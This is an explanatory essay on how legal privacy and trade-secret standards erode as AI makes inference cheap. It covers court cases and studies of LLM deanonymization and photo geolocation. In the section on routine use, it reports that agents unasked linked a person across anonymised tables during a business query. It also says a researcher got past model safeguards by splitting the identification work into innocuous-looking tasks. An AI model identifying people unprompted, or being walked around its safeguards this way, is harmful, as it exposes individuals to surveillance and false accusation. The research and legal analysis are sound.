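# Legal standards that weaken as AI makes inference cheap

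## How a legal protection can depend on what is difficult to do

Privacy law limits what governments, companies and other people may find out about a person and what they may do with that information. Some of its rules forbid a specific act, such as opening someone else's mail. Others set a general standard, for instance whether an expectation of privacy is "reasonable", and leave a judge or regulator to apply it. The decision often depends on how hard it is at the time to follow a person, gather scattered records about them, or work out who wrote an unsigned text. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes such work easier, especially inference, which means using other data to derive a fact nobody disclosed, such as an identity, habit, illness or location. The protection people get from a law can therefore change even when its text stays the same.

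### Limits that come from law and limits that come from cost

Lawmakers can forbid conduct, or they can leave it unregulated because it is already too difficult or expensive for many people to do. Harry Surden's *Structural Rights in Privacy* (2007) argues that much of privacy exists only because invading it is difficult or expensive. Following Lawrence Lessig, Surden counts four things that regulate behaviour: law, markets, social norms and structure, meaning the physical and technical facts of the world. All four work by making some activity more burdensome. A fence is a structural constraint that somebody built on purpose. Surden focuses on constraints that nobody designed, which he calls latent structural constraints. These are burdens that follow from the state of technology and keep an activity from becoming widespread.

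One of Surden's examples is the paper court file. A single case could produce hundreds or thousands of documents, some containing social security numbers or financial details. The files were public, but to find one number a person had to travel to the records office, ask a clerk for the boxes and read through them by hand. Legislators had no need to forbid trawling through court files for strangers' bank details, because the work made it impractical on any scale for almost everyone. Once courts put searchable files on public websites, that protection disappeared without any legislature voting to remove it. Surden also mentions DNA. In 2007, sequencing a stranger's genome to look for disease risks was so expensive that the price effectively prohibited it.

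Surden calls this protection a structural privacy right, drawing on the jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who defined a negative right by the duty of other people to refrain from something. If cost makes other people refrain as reliably as a statute would, the person they leave alone holds something that works like a right. A technology that removes the cost affects that person much as repealing a privacy statute would, but it requires no public decision.

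The difficulty or expense of an act protects better than law does in one respect. People can break nearly any law, and economists expect them to do so when the gain exceeds the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection and conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment. Speed limits deter in this way, whereas a driver whose car's computer prevents it from going above 100 miles per hour has no such choice to make. But a limit that consists only of difficulty or expense disappears when the act becomes easy and cheap. Surden describes this loss as sudden in some passages and as slow erosion in others, and the two descriptions are compatible. The price of a search may fall a little every year, yet few people will run the search until it costs less than the result is worth to them, and then many may start at about the same time.

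Something can be difficult without anyone having a right to keep it that way. Paper files, for example, kept out honest researchers as well as identity thieves. Surden accepts this. He writes that whether people have a privacy interest in a given piece of information is a question of public policy, and he advises against simply rebuilding the old obstacle by statute. He suggests that policymakers ask which difficulty a technology reduces, which unwanted behaviour that difficulty had been limiting, and what else could limit it without blocking useful applications. His theory is therefore more useful for identifying protections that are about to disappear than for deciding which of them should be replaced.

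### Searches, warrants and records in other people's hands

Much of the relevant law comes from the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects" from unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. Under the amendment, the government conducts a search when it physically intrudes on private property to obtain information or, since *Katz v. United States* (1967), when it intrudes on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Police normally need a warrant to conduct a search. A neutral magistrate may issue one only if the police show probable cause (good grounds to expect evidence of a crime) and specify what they will search.

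If an investigative method is not a search, the amendment requires none of this. Unless a statute restricts the method, the police may use it on anyone, without giving a reason, as often as their budget allows.

The third-party doctrine puts a great deal of information in that position. Under this rule, a person loses Fourth Amendment protection in information voluntarily given to someone else. A central early case is *United States v. Miller* (1976), decided by the Supreme Court. Federal agents investigating an untaxed whiskey distillery had subpoenaed records from the two banks where Mitch Miller kept accounts. A subpoena of this kind is an order to produce records, and it needs no prior approval from a judge. The banks handed over copies of cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. The Court found no legitimate expectation of privacy in these papers, because a depositor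 "takes the risk, in revealing his affairs to another," that the bank will pass the information to the government.

The Supreme Court's *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same reasoning to telephone numbers. A robbery victim in Baltimore was getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. At the request of the police, who had no warrant, the phone company recorded the numbers dialled from the home of a suspect, Michael Smith. Smith conceded that he could have expected no privacy if he had placed his calls through a human operator, but he argued that automatic equipment was different because it usually kept no record of local calls. The majority treated the equipment as the modern counterpart of the operator and declined to reach a different result just because the company "has decided to automate". The comparison is fair enough for one man's calls, but it leaves out scale,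 since a machine can log the calls of far more people than an operator can attend to.

The third-party doctrine survives, with a large exception. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), a Supreme Court majority held that police conduct a search when they obtain a phone's location records from Google, even if the records cover only two hours. The majority considered such records far more revealing than cheques or dialled numbers, and doubted that people "share" their movements with a company just by using a phone they can hardly do without.

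### The facts that standards refer to

An anchor is the fact about the world that a legal standard refers to. If that fact changes, the standard produces a different result, even though nobody has amended it. Four kinds of anchor are worth distinguishing because they do not all change for the same reasons.

A legal protection can depend on what an investigator can afford. In *Chatrie* the Supreme Court explained why long-term tracking of a car intrudes on privacy even when the car stays on public roads. It repeated Justice Alito's 2012 observation that before the digital age, following a suspect for any length of time was "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". The privacy of Surden's court files depended even more on cost, because no legal rule protected it.

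A legal protection can also depend on what the public commonly does. In *Smith*, the Supreme Court majority relied on telephone practices of the 1970s. Subscribers saw their long-distance calls listed on monthly bills. Companies routinely used recording devices to check billing and detect fraud, and most phone books included a notice that the company could help trace nuisance calls. The majority concluded from these practices that people in general did not expect the numbers they dialled to stay secret. Different billing practices might have supported a different conclusion about what customers expect, although the majority insisted that the constitutional result did not depend on whether the company chose to record a particular call.

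Society's expectations are a third anchor, and they often depend indirectly on cost. The Court repeated an argument in *Chatrie* that tracking was expensive, so the police rarely did it, and people therefore came to expect that nobody was secretly cataloguing their every movement. The Constitution protects that expectation. Justice Marshall had warned in his *Smith* dissent that if protection depends on the risks people know about, officials can shrink it by announcing that they will monitor a random sample of the mail. He wanted courts to ask instead which risks a person "should be forced to assume in a free and open society". Such a standard depends much less on current practice, if at all, and judges have to supply the values themselves.

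The last anchor, what is already available, is easiest to see outside privacy. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) examines the law on taking a finished product apart to learn how it works. Trade secret law protects valuable confidential information unless competitors already know it or can readily ascertain it by proper means, which include reverse engineering. A design that takes months of skilled work to uncover is therefore a trade secret, but one that anyone can see by opening the case is not. The owner of a trade secret can sue a thief or an employee who leaks it, but not a rival who spends months working it out from the product.

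### Three directions of movement

When capability grows, an anchored standard can protect less, protect more, or come to cover the wrong cases.

A hypothetical example shows how much protection people can lose without any change in the law. Suppose a police department has $1 million to spend on dossiers about individuals, which it compiles entirely from records it may obtain without a warrant. If compiling a dossier by hand costs $2,000, the department can cover 500 people. If a machine lowers the cost to $2, the same budget covers 500,000. In a city of that size, the police go from having a file on one resident in a thousand to having one on everybody, using records they could already obtain.

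The price of a dossier also affects whom the police choose to investigate. Say that solving a case is worth 20,000 dollars to the department (again an invented figure). At 2,000 dollars, a dossier is worth compiling only if it has at least a one in ten chance of solving a case, so an officer needs some reason to choose this person over another. At 2 dollars, a chance of one in 10,000 is enough, so the officer needs almost no reason. The old price therefore partly served the purpose of a probable cause requirement. This calculation leaves out the time officers need to read a dossier and act on it, which may not fall by the same factor. The department would hold a file on every resident that it could consult later, though it would not immediately become a thousand times as intrusive.

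A dispute in early 2026 between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War was partly about this kind of change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI can assemble these records into a comprehensive picture of any person's life. He argued that, to the extent mass domestic surveillance is legal, this is only because the law "has not yet caught up" with AI. The Department insisted on contracts that allow "any lawful use". Such a clause keeps the limits that legislators wrote into law, but not the protection people had because their records were difficult to combine.

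Amodei was a party to the dispute, but Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) also reported a lack of federal limits on what the government can do with commercially available data, and that rival OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon did not explicitly prohibit buying it. *Chatrie* came four months later and concerned records that police had demanded from Google under a warrant rather than bought.

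Trade secrets are losing protection in a similar way. If an AI agent can work out in hours what used to take months, more designs become readily ascertainable. Mandel and colleagues write that this reasoning, taken to its conclusion, would end trade secret status for any app a user can download and for the software inside consumer goods. Courts may well not go that far, but if they did, the companies that make these products would lose both their head start over honest rivals and any trade secret claim against someone who stole the information.

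Someone usually has to decide to extend a legal protection. In 2018, the Supreme Court held that obtaining seven days of phone location records was a search, but it left open whether the same was true for shorter periods. In *Chatrie*, which involved a more precise technology, it extended the holding to two hours. The warrant requirement expanded as capability grew because the majority measured police conduct against the privacy people had before the technology existed. The reach of data protection law can expand without a new ruling. Where the law covers data that someone could reasonably be expected to link to a person, it covers more data as linking becomes easier.

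A standard can also stop serving its purpose even though it still covers the same conduct. US copyright law bans the distribution of tools designed primarily to break digital locks, but generally leaves general-purpose tools alone. That made sense when general-purpose tools were of little use without an expert. Mandel and colleagues find that general-purpose AI agents now match or outperform the specialised tools for many uses, and that they do not fit easily into any branch of the ban. A hobbyist who publishes a small program for unlocking one brand of device still risks liability, while the supplier of an agent that can unlock many brands may not.

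The rule that people can expect little privacy in public comes from cases about the analog surveillance of the 1960s to the 1990s, according to the law review article *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision*. Police analysts can now have software search a city's camera footage for every white van or red hat and trace each one's earlier movements. A court that applies the old cases mechanically will treat that search the same as an officer looking around from a street corner.

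The direction in which a standard moves therefore depends partly on its anchor and partly on who responds. For reverse engineering, Mandel and colleagues describe four possible responses without endorsing any: leave the law as it is and see how people adapt, tighten it to restore the old balance, remove existing constraints on the activity that has become easier, or strike a new compromise that ties the privilege to ownership of the device. The last three require a court or legislature to act. While neither acts, the law stays as it is and the cost of the technology determines how much protection remains.

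## What it now costs to infer facts about a person

The cost of watching someone fell steeply before language models were used for it. Bankston and Soltani (2014), in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*, estimated what investigators pay to track a suspect by different methods. They based their scenario on *United States v. Jones* (2012), in which police tracked a man's car for 28 days with a GPS device. They assumed that federal agents wanted to follow the car continuously and in secret. An FBI agent's pay and benefits came to about $50 an hour. A suspect can easily spot or lose a single pursuer, so covert pursuit took five agents on foot or five cars.

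| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Five agents on foot | $250 | $168,000 |
| Five cars | $275 | $184,800 |
| One car following a radio beeper | $105 | $70,760 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 |
| Phone location from the carrier | $0.04 to $4.17 | $30 to $2,800 |

Pursuit with five cars cost about 770 times as much as tracking with a GPS device. The beeper, a transmitter that agents follow from a few miles away, cost only about 60% less than pursuit because two people still had to stay on duty. GPS tracking required only four hours of labour, to fit and remove the device, and a $40 monthly fee. A second month of GPS tracking therefore added only $40, while a second month of pursuit cost as much as the first.

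Bankston and Soltani derived a rule of thumb from these figures that a technique violates a reasonable expectation of privacy if it cuts the cost of surveillance to a tenth or less. They concede that the factor of ten is somewhat arbitrary. The rule also compares a technique mainly with the generation just before it, so two successive fivefold reductions would make surveillance 25 times cheaper without triggering the rule.

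The estimates cover only the collection of location data. They exclude equipment and the work of reviewing and using the data, which people still had to do in 2014. Language models (AI systems that read and write text) can now do much of that work. They can also use posts and pictures that people have already published, which leaves little to collect.

### Naming the person behind an anonymous account

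A few ordinary details can single a person out. For most mobile phone users, four points of time and place are enough. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed a similar attack by matching anonymous film ratings released by Netflix with public ratings on the film site IMDb. Their method needed a purpose-built program and data in table form, such as titles, star ratings and dates. Most online writing is not in table form, and identifying its authors took skilled investigators, who reserved the work for important targets.

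Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether language models could identify people from their posts. They tested this on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their LinkedIn profiles in their public biographies, so the researchers knew the correct answers. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, links and account handles. An agent, meaning a model that can search the web and choose its own next step, then tried to identify the user from the summary. It named 226 of the 338 people correctly and 25 incorrectly, and gave no name for nearly all the others.

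The system's recall, the share of findable people whom it names correctly, is 67% here. Its precision, the share of its answers that are correct, is 90%. A system can usually raise its precision by answering only when the evidence is strong, but this lowers its recall.

An AI agent produced each profile in minutes for $1 to $4, while a dedicated human investigator might need hours. Three hours at the FBI rate of $50 an hour would cost $150, roughly 40 to 150 times as much. Lermen and colleagues attribute the change to cost, and do not think the models find anything that a skilled investigator would miss.

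An agent on the open web relies on search engines whose workings researchers cannot inspect, so the team also built a closed test. Given a profile from one collection, the system must find the same person's profile in a second collection. A model first summarizes the identifying details in each person's posts, such as a profession, a city or an unusual hobby. The system turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and uses the embeddings to shortlist profiles from thousands of candidates. A model then reasons over the shortlist and picks the most likely match or none. Finally, the system scores or ranks the proposed matches by plausibility, so the researchers can discard weaker ones until they reach the precision they want.

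The team ran three versions of this test. The first matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts. The second split each Reddit user's activity into two artificial accounts by film forum, and the third split it by date, with a year's gap between the halves.

| Task | Candidates | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision | Older method at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 54% | 45% | 0.1% |
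| Reddit users across film forums | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users before and after a gap | 10,000 | 67% | 38% | 0.2% |

The reasoning step accounted for most of the system's success in the LinkedIn test. Without it, recall at 99% precision was 4.4%. Increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 only reduced recall at 90% precision from 68% to 55%. People who had written about more things were much easier to identify. In the film test, the system found 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

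The older method's near-zero scores somewhat understate its ability, because Narayanan and Shmatikov designed it for ratings, not conversation. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also ran a test on Netflix ratings. They gave agents a few slightly falsified ratings and asked which of 1,000 anonymous users had made them. With eight ratings, the old method and the agents all succeeded at least 97% of the time. With only two, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 79% of the time, the old method 56% to 60% depending on its settings, and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 53%. On structured data, language models improve modestly on a program from 2008, and not in every case. But they can also work from ordinary prose, and a person who can only describe the task in plain English can use them to do it.

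### The Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI in their work, conducted by an AI tool, Anthropic Interviewer, and with some identifying details redacted. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) selected the 24 of the 125 interviews with scientists that appeared to mention a published work, and tried to identify that work. A model with web search looked for publications that fitted each description, and Li checked the strongest matches by hand. Six interviews led to a specific publication, a quarter of those attempted and about 5% of all the interviews with scientists. Some of the publications were single-author theses, which identify the interviewee. A paper with several authors only limits who the interviewee could be. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

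Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts released, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". But in the script for its general workforce interviews, Anthropic had assured participants that nobody would attribute their answers to them personally.

Other teams got similar results. Lermen and colleagues tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had found nine and given two wrong answers. Ko and colleagues found six, though they cannot tell whether these are the same six people Li found. Nobody outside Anthropic has an answer key, so all these counts rest on the researchers' judgement.

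The scientists were also easier to identify than most. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, ran an agent on all 1,250 interviews, and the first pass produced a strong candidate for 124. In 60 of those cases, the agent had only found the published dataset. After repeated runs, 43 interviews (3.4%) kept leading to the same person.

To measure success properly, Wen and Li then generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had taken part in question-and-answer sessions on Reddit. The five best set-ups correctly named 47% to 48% of these people. Two of the five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a supplier's restrictions. With web search switched off, three open-weight models still named 15% to 28% of the people from what they had learned in training.

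Ordinary redaction did little to prevent this. At least one model had already identified the interviewee in each of 143 interviews. After software masked the names of people, places and organisations, at least one model could still identify the interviewee in 85% of them. The identifying information was usually a combination of details that were not names, such as a role, a project and a span of years. Replacing such details with false ones lowered the average success rate from 75% to 34%, but it also makes the interviews less useful to anyone studying them.

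### Personal details, adverts and photographs

An investigator may need a fact about someone but not their name. Robin Staab and colleagues first showed in 2023 that language models could infer traits such as location, occupation and income from online comments. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how little information this takes. Someone complains about traffic at the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before the Maghrib prayer and paying 28 for karak tea and snacks. They also remember coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. The writer states neither a country nor an age, but the prices fit Qatar's currency and the school memory suggests an age of about 28 to 33. Lermen and colleagues cite a 2025 system, AutoProfiler, whose four cooperating agents extracted personal attributes from pseudonymous accounts with 85% to 92% accuracy.

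Inferences are less accurate when the evidence is weaker. In *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), a model inferred traits from the adverts a person had seen online. It chose the right age bracket 41% of the time, about twice as often as always guessing the most common bracket would, and its average error was less than one bracket. It chose the right political party 32% of the time, against 25% for human judges. An error rate that high may be tolerable for an advertiser who wants to improve the odds of reaching the right people, but hardly for an official deciding about one person.

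Photographs can also reveal where they were taken. For *Not Where You Think* (2026), Shi, Xiao and colleagues assembled 525 ordinary outdoor pictures from around the world, without landmarks, location data or other direct clues to place. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 26% of them within one kilometre of the right spot and 58% within 25 kilometres, for about 17 cents a picture. Vegetation, terrain and building density generally narrowed down the region, and small local details identified the street. Some of the remaining 42% of guesses missed by a very long way.

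*Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested how often AI models could work out where a photo was taken to within 1,850 feet. California's privacy law treats data that places someone within that distance as "precise geolocation", a sensitive category. On 500 pictures taken in California, including staged selfies and private homes, models built for step-by-step reasoning came that close 12% of the time with one guess and 15% with three, about twice the rate of people without special training, who could search the internet.

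Success depends heavily on the pictures. In *Evaluation of Geolocation Capabilities of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), the older Gemini 2.5 Pro located 49% of a different set of pictures to within a kilometre. People can also defend themselves to some extent. When Shi and colleagues had a model alter a few small, telling details in each picture, the share that Gemini 3 Flash located to within a kilometre dropped from 26% to 4%. But the owner has to do this before posting, because it doesn't protect copies already in circulation.

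### The price of running a model

These costs will probably keep falling. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) compared the cost of running models on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming between April 2024 and November 2025. For the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. They attribute about a factor of three to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition.

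The research group Epoch AI had earlier found much faster price declines, from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the test and score, and 40-fold for matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions. Epoch measured the price per token, the small unit of text by which suppliers charge, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the whole test. Newer models often produce many more tokens to reach an answer, so the lower estimate is the better guide to the cost of a finished task, such as identifying an author. At that rate, a profile that costs $2 today would cost 20 to 40 cents in a year and 2 to 8 cents in two, if the price of this task falls like the price of the tests and web search charges fall with it.

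The newest models have not become cheaper to use. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models grew and reasoned at greater length. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that token prices have fallen roughly 600-fold since 2020, but with no clear trend among flagship models. An inference that only an expensive model can make this year may therefore cost too much for mass use now but become affordable on a cheaper model in a year or two.

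### False matches in a large population

A method that is highly precise in an experiment may be less precise in real use. In most of the tests above, every anonymous profile had a correct match among the candidates. In practice, many profiles will have none, and for each of these the method could name an innocent person.

Suppose an agency wants to know which of one million anonymous accounts belong to people on a list. Its system correctly identifies half of the accounts whose owners are on the list and attaches a wrong name to 1% of all accounts, whether or not the owner is listed. (These rates are invented.) If every owner is on the list, the system produces 500,000 correct names and 10,000 wrong ones, so about 98% of its identifications are correct. If one owner in 100 is on the list, it produces 5,000 correct names and still 10,000 wrong ones, so a third are correct. If one owner in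 10,000 is on the list, it produces 50 correct names and 10,000 wrong ones, so about 0.5% are correct.

Lermen and colleagues give the general formula:

Precision = πT / (πT + πF + (1 − π)N)

Here π is the share of accounts that have a match. Of those accounts, the system names a share T correctly and a share F wrongly. N is the share of accounts without a match that the system names anyway. As π shrinks, the result depends increasingly on N.

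The researchers report that even if only one account in 10,000 has a match, their system could find at least 9% of the matches at 90% precision. They had too little data to support that claim. Among a million accounts there would be 100 matches, and the system would find nine, so at 90% precision it could give only one wrong name. The researchers tested 5,000 profiles without a match. One false match among these would imply about 200 per million, so they must have based their estimate on seeing none. But with no errors in 5,000 trials, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 5,000, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, the system would give about 600 wrong names per million accounts, along with the nine correct ones.

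Lermen and colleagues also argue that their error rates should carry over to the wider internet even if their recall does not, since a well-calibrated system should not guess wrongly more often about average users. Wen and Li's results cast some doubt on this. Among answers the models marked as high-confidence, 90% were right for professors and only 48% for actors. These figures pool strong and weak models, but they suggest that a system that is reliable about people with an indexed publication record may be much less reliable about others.

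How much false matches matter depends on what the agency does with the results. In the one-in-100 case, it has narrowed a million accounts to 15,000 leads, a third of them correct, which many investigators would welcome. Checking each lead for an hour at $50 an hour would cost $750,000, so human labour still limits what the agency can do. The agency would also be investigating 10,000 people for things they did not write. If it skips the checks, it saves the money, but those people bear the consequences of its errors.

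### From experiments to routine use

Nearly all the people in these tests had left unusually clear traces. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, and the Reddit interviewees had gone online to talk about themselves. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the population. Ko and colleagues succeeded less often with ordinary material. They picked 30 conversations from 1,916 chatbot sessions because they seemed relevant to privacy, and masked the direct identifiers. Their agent could identify one person. They write that such cases show that identification happens, but not how often.

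Suppliers' safeguards stop some attempts. When Lermen and colleagues tested their agent on the Anthropic interviews, it refused or gave no answer for 22 of the 33 scientists. Wen and Li found that instructing models to protect privacy lowered average success from 75% to 22%, although the models had often retrieved the person's name before withholding it. Such measures are less effective against a determined person. Li got round the safeguards by dividing the work into tasks that each looked harmless, and anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the privacy instruction.

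AI agents can also identify people without being asked to. Ko and colleagues gave agents two tables, one of them anonymous, and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the one person who appeared in both tables in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in 0% to 25%. Each table held only ten records, far fewer than a real customer database. Still, a company could make anonymous records subject to data protection law without deciding to identify anyone.

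## Reasonable expectation of privacy

Charles Katz was a bookmaker who did business from public telephone booths in Los Angeles. FBI agents taped a microphone to the top of a booth and recorded his calls without a warrant. In 1967 the U.S. Supreme Court held that this was a search, although it probably was not one under the older law, because the microphone never penetrated the booth. In a separate opinion, Justice John Harlan set out the two-part test that courts still use: the person must actually have expected privacy, and society must be prepared to accept that expectation as reasonable.

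Most of the dispute is about the word "reasonable", which has two readings. On the empirical reading, courts ask what people actually expect, which a survey could measure. On the normative reading, they ask what people ought to be able to expect, whatever they have grown used to. Suppose everyone in a country knows the police read all email. Nobody expects email to be private, so reading it is not a search on the empirical reading, but it may still be one on the normative reading. The Supreme Court has never settled on one reading. In *Smith*, the majority reasoned from what telephone customers knew about their bills, while Justice Marshall's dissent took the normative view.

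### The erosion argument

If courts use the empirical reading, the spread of a technology can lower protection by itself. The argument runs as follows:

1. The Fourth Amendment protects the privacy that people expect.
2. People expect whatever commonly happens.
3. Technology changes what commonly happens.
4. Therefore, as surveillance technology spreads, the amendment protects less, although nobody has decided that it should.

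Marinotti's *Escaping Circularity* describes a different loop, which lawyers complain about more often. Supposedly, courts base their rulings on what society expects, and society bases its expectations on those rulings. Judges shape expectations in this loop, whereas devices shape them in the erosion argument, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

Technology clearly changes surveillance practice, since tracking and identifying people now costs far less than it used to. It is less clear whether it also changes people's expectations of privacy. The public never hears about much of what the police do, and people cannot adjust their expectations to practices they don't know about. Consumer devices probably have more influence, since anyone with a doorbell camera knows what such cameras record.

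Only part of the law ties protection to expectations of privacy. Physical intrusion on property remains a search however common it becomes, and the Supreme Court relied on physical intrusion in *Jones*, which concerned a GPS device on a suspect's car.

Wide adoption can even increase protection. In *Chatrie* the government argued that users of Google's location service had volunteered their data, because only about a third of account holders had switched the service on. It conceded that the case would be "much closer" at 80%. On this reasoning, the more people use a service, the harder it is to argue that they chose to give up their privacy. The Supreme Court refused to make protection depend on a percentage. It asked whether users would lose protection if a popular feature became less popular, and how a police officer could know in advance whether a service had enough users for protection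 to apply.

The popularity of a device therefore strengthens a suspect's claim to privacy when the suspect holds the device, as with a phone that nearly everyone carries, but weakens that claim when the police hold the device.

### *Kyllo* and devices in general public use

In January 1992, a federal agent and a colleague pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's home in Florence, Oregon, from a car outside. The imager showed that a side wall and the roof over the garage were much warmer than the neighbouring homes, which was consistent with someone growing marijuana inside under powerful lamps. The agents used the scan, some tips and Kyllo's utility bills to obtain a warrant, and found more than 100 plants.

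In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search. Under Justice Scalia's majority opinion, police conduct a search when they use sense-enhancing technology to learn something about the inside of a home that they could otherwise have learned only by entering it. The rule applies "at least" where the technology is not "in general public use". Scalia wrote that the rule was meant to preserve the degree of privacy people had when the Fourth Amendment was adopted.

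The condition that a technology not be "in general public use" works against the aim of preserving the privacy people had in 1791. Nobody then could measure the heat of a wall from across the street. If thermal imagers became as common as binoculars, and the police could then use them freely, householders would have less privacy than in 1791. Justice Stevens, dissenting in Kyllo, called the criterion "somewhat perverse" because the threat to privacy grows as intrusive equipment becomes easier to get. He also doubted that the imager in the case was outside general public use. Manufacturers had made close to a thousand units of that model, 4,000 to 5,000 of its predecessor and 5,000 to 6,000 of a competing product, and anyone could rent one by calling a toll-free number. The majority did not say how many units would amount to general public use.

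Scalia replied that the "general public use" condition came from earlier cases. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), police flew over a fenced yard at 1,000 feet and spotted marijuana, and the Court found no search because flights at that height were routine. Scalia saw no need to re-examine the condition in Kyllo's case because thermal imaging was plainly not routine. He wrote that using such technology on a home is a search "at least" where it is not in general public use, so a later court could still hold that scanning a home with a common device is a search.

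Now take a capability that any phone owner has. An officer on the pavement photographs the front of a house and asks an AI app what is probably going on inside. The model picks out condensation on one window, foil behind another and a new extractor vent, and answers that somebody may be growing marijuana. (The example is invented.)

The phone and the app are in general public use, which suggests that the officer has not conducted a search. A defence lawyer would describe the technology more narrowly, as software for inferring what is inside a home from its exterior, and few people use their phones for that. *Kyllo* contains no rule about how narrowly to describe a technology, and the description could decide a case like this one.

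The police have a second argument that does not depend on how many people own the app. Stevens wrote that drawing conclusions from publicly visible facts cannot be a search. The majority answered that if he meant only "that an inference is not a search, we certainly agree", so all nine justices accepted that an inference alone is not a search. The scan was a search because it measured heat, and the police could not excuse the measurement by pointing out that they still had to interpret it. The officer with the phone has recorded only what a passer-by could see. *Kyllo* protects a home far better against new sensors than against new ways of drawing inferences from what existing sensors record, so the officer would probably win even if the app were rare.

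### The cameras outside Travis Tuggle's home

Twenty years later, a federal appeals court applied the condition to cameras, which nearly everyone owns. Investigators of a methamphetamine ring in Illinois had, without a warrant, fixed three cameras to utility poles near Travis Tuggle's home. They installed the first in August 2014 and left the cameras running until March 2016. The cameras recorded day and night, and agents could zoom and turn them remotely. Officers counted more than 100 suspected deliveries in the footage. Tuggle pleaded guilty but kept his right to appeal over the cameras, and was sentenced to 30 years.

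The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Travis Tuggle* (2021) upheld the use of this evidence. The judges only briefly considered whether Tuggle himself had expected privacy. They noted that he had put up no fence, and cited an argument by Orin Kerr, a leading Fourth Amendment scholar, that this half of the test doesn't affect results. On the other half, they called the case a straightforward application of *Kyllo* because cameras were in general public use, found in the pockets of virtually all Americans and on doorbells and shop ceilings. They also rejected a separate argument based on the length of the surveillance.

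The court described the technology broadly, as cameras, which most Americans own. Very few Americans own three cameras that film a neighbour's front door for 18 months and stream the pictures to an office, but the court held that remote control and replay made no difference.

The judges ruled for the government but warned that such rulings lead to a "perilous circularity," in which people adopt a technology, their expectations of privacy fall, and the police may then use it with fewer constitutional limits. They predicted the same course for drones, facial recognition and smart household devices, and suggested that it may soon be time to revisit the *Katz* test.

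The judges also refused to rely on a common argument for such surveillance, that officers could in theory have watched the house in person. The cameras ran for about 554 days. Having one agent watch around the clock for that long would have cost about $665,000, at the $50 an hour that Bankston and Soltani estimated for an FBI agent. The court considered it a fiction that the government could realistically have kept up such a watch for more than a few days.

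*Tuggle* is weaker evidence for the erosion argument than its language suggests. The cameras filmed only what was visible from the street, which courts had long allowed police to observe, so the court might well have reached the same result if cameras had been rare. The case does show how easily judges can treat a device's popularity as proof of what society expects.

In 2024 the Seventh Circuit reaffirmed its *Tuggle* ruling in *United States v. Charles House*. But the full First Circuit, another federal appeals court, deadlocked in 2022 on whether prolonged filming of a home from a pole is a search, and South Dakota's highest court has held that two months of it was. The Supreme Court declined to hear Tuggle's appeal, and *Unmanned Stakeouts* (Khabbaz, 2022) describes that as a missed opportunity to update the law.

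### Whether expectations really move

The Seventh Circuit assumed that expectations of privacy fall as people take up new technology. The best evidence on how stable these expectations are comes from surveys about *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held unanimously that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. Kugler and Strahilevitz (2017), in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, compared how much privacy the public expected in a phone's contents before the ruling, immediately after it, and one and two years later.

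Expectations of privacy rose slightly right after the *Riley* ruling, but only among the 40% of respondents who said they had heard of it. The increase had disappeared a year later, and expectations were still at their original level after two years. Kugler and Strahilevitz conclude that circularity is weak and short-lived even under ideal conditions, when a decision is clear, unanimous and widely reported.

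These surveys are good evidence against the loop in which judges shape expectations. They bear less directly on the erosion argument, because most people never read a court opinion but see the cameras on their neighbours' doors every day. *Riley* also increased protection, and people might respond differently to a ruling or a device that reduces it. Finally, two years is a short time to detect gradual change. Still, anyone who claims that expectations adapt quickly now needs evidence to counter these surveys.

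Scott-Hayward and Fradella (2025) studied how lawyers use empirical research, including surveys, in briefs about Fourth Amendment privacy, and found that few courts had embraced it in their opinions. Judges who base the test on what the public actually expects must estimate those expectations when they have no data, and the number of devices in circulation is an easy substitute. Protection can then fall even if the public's expectations stay the same, because it depends on what judges believe those expectations are.

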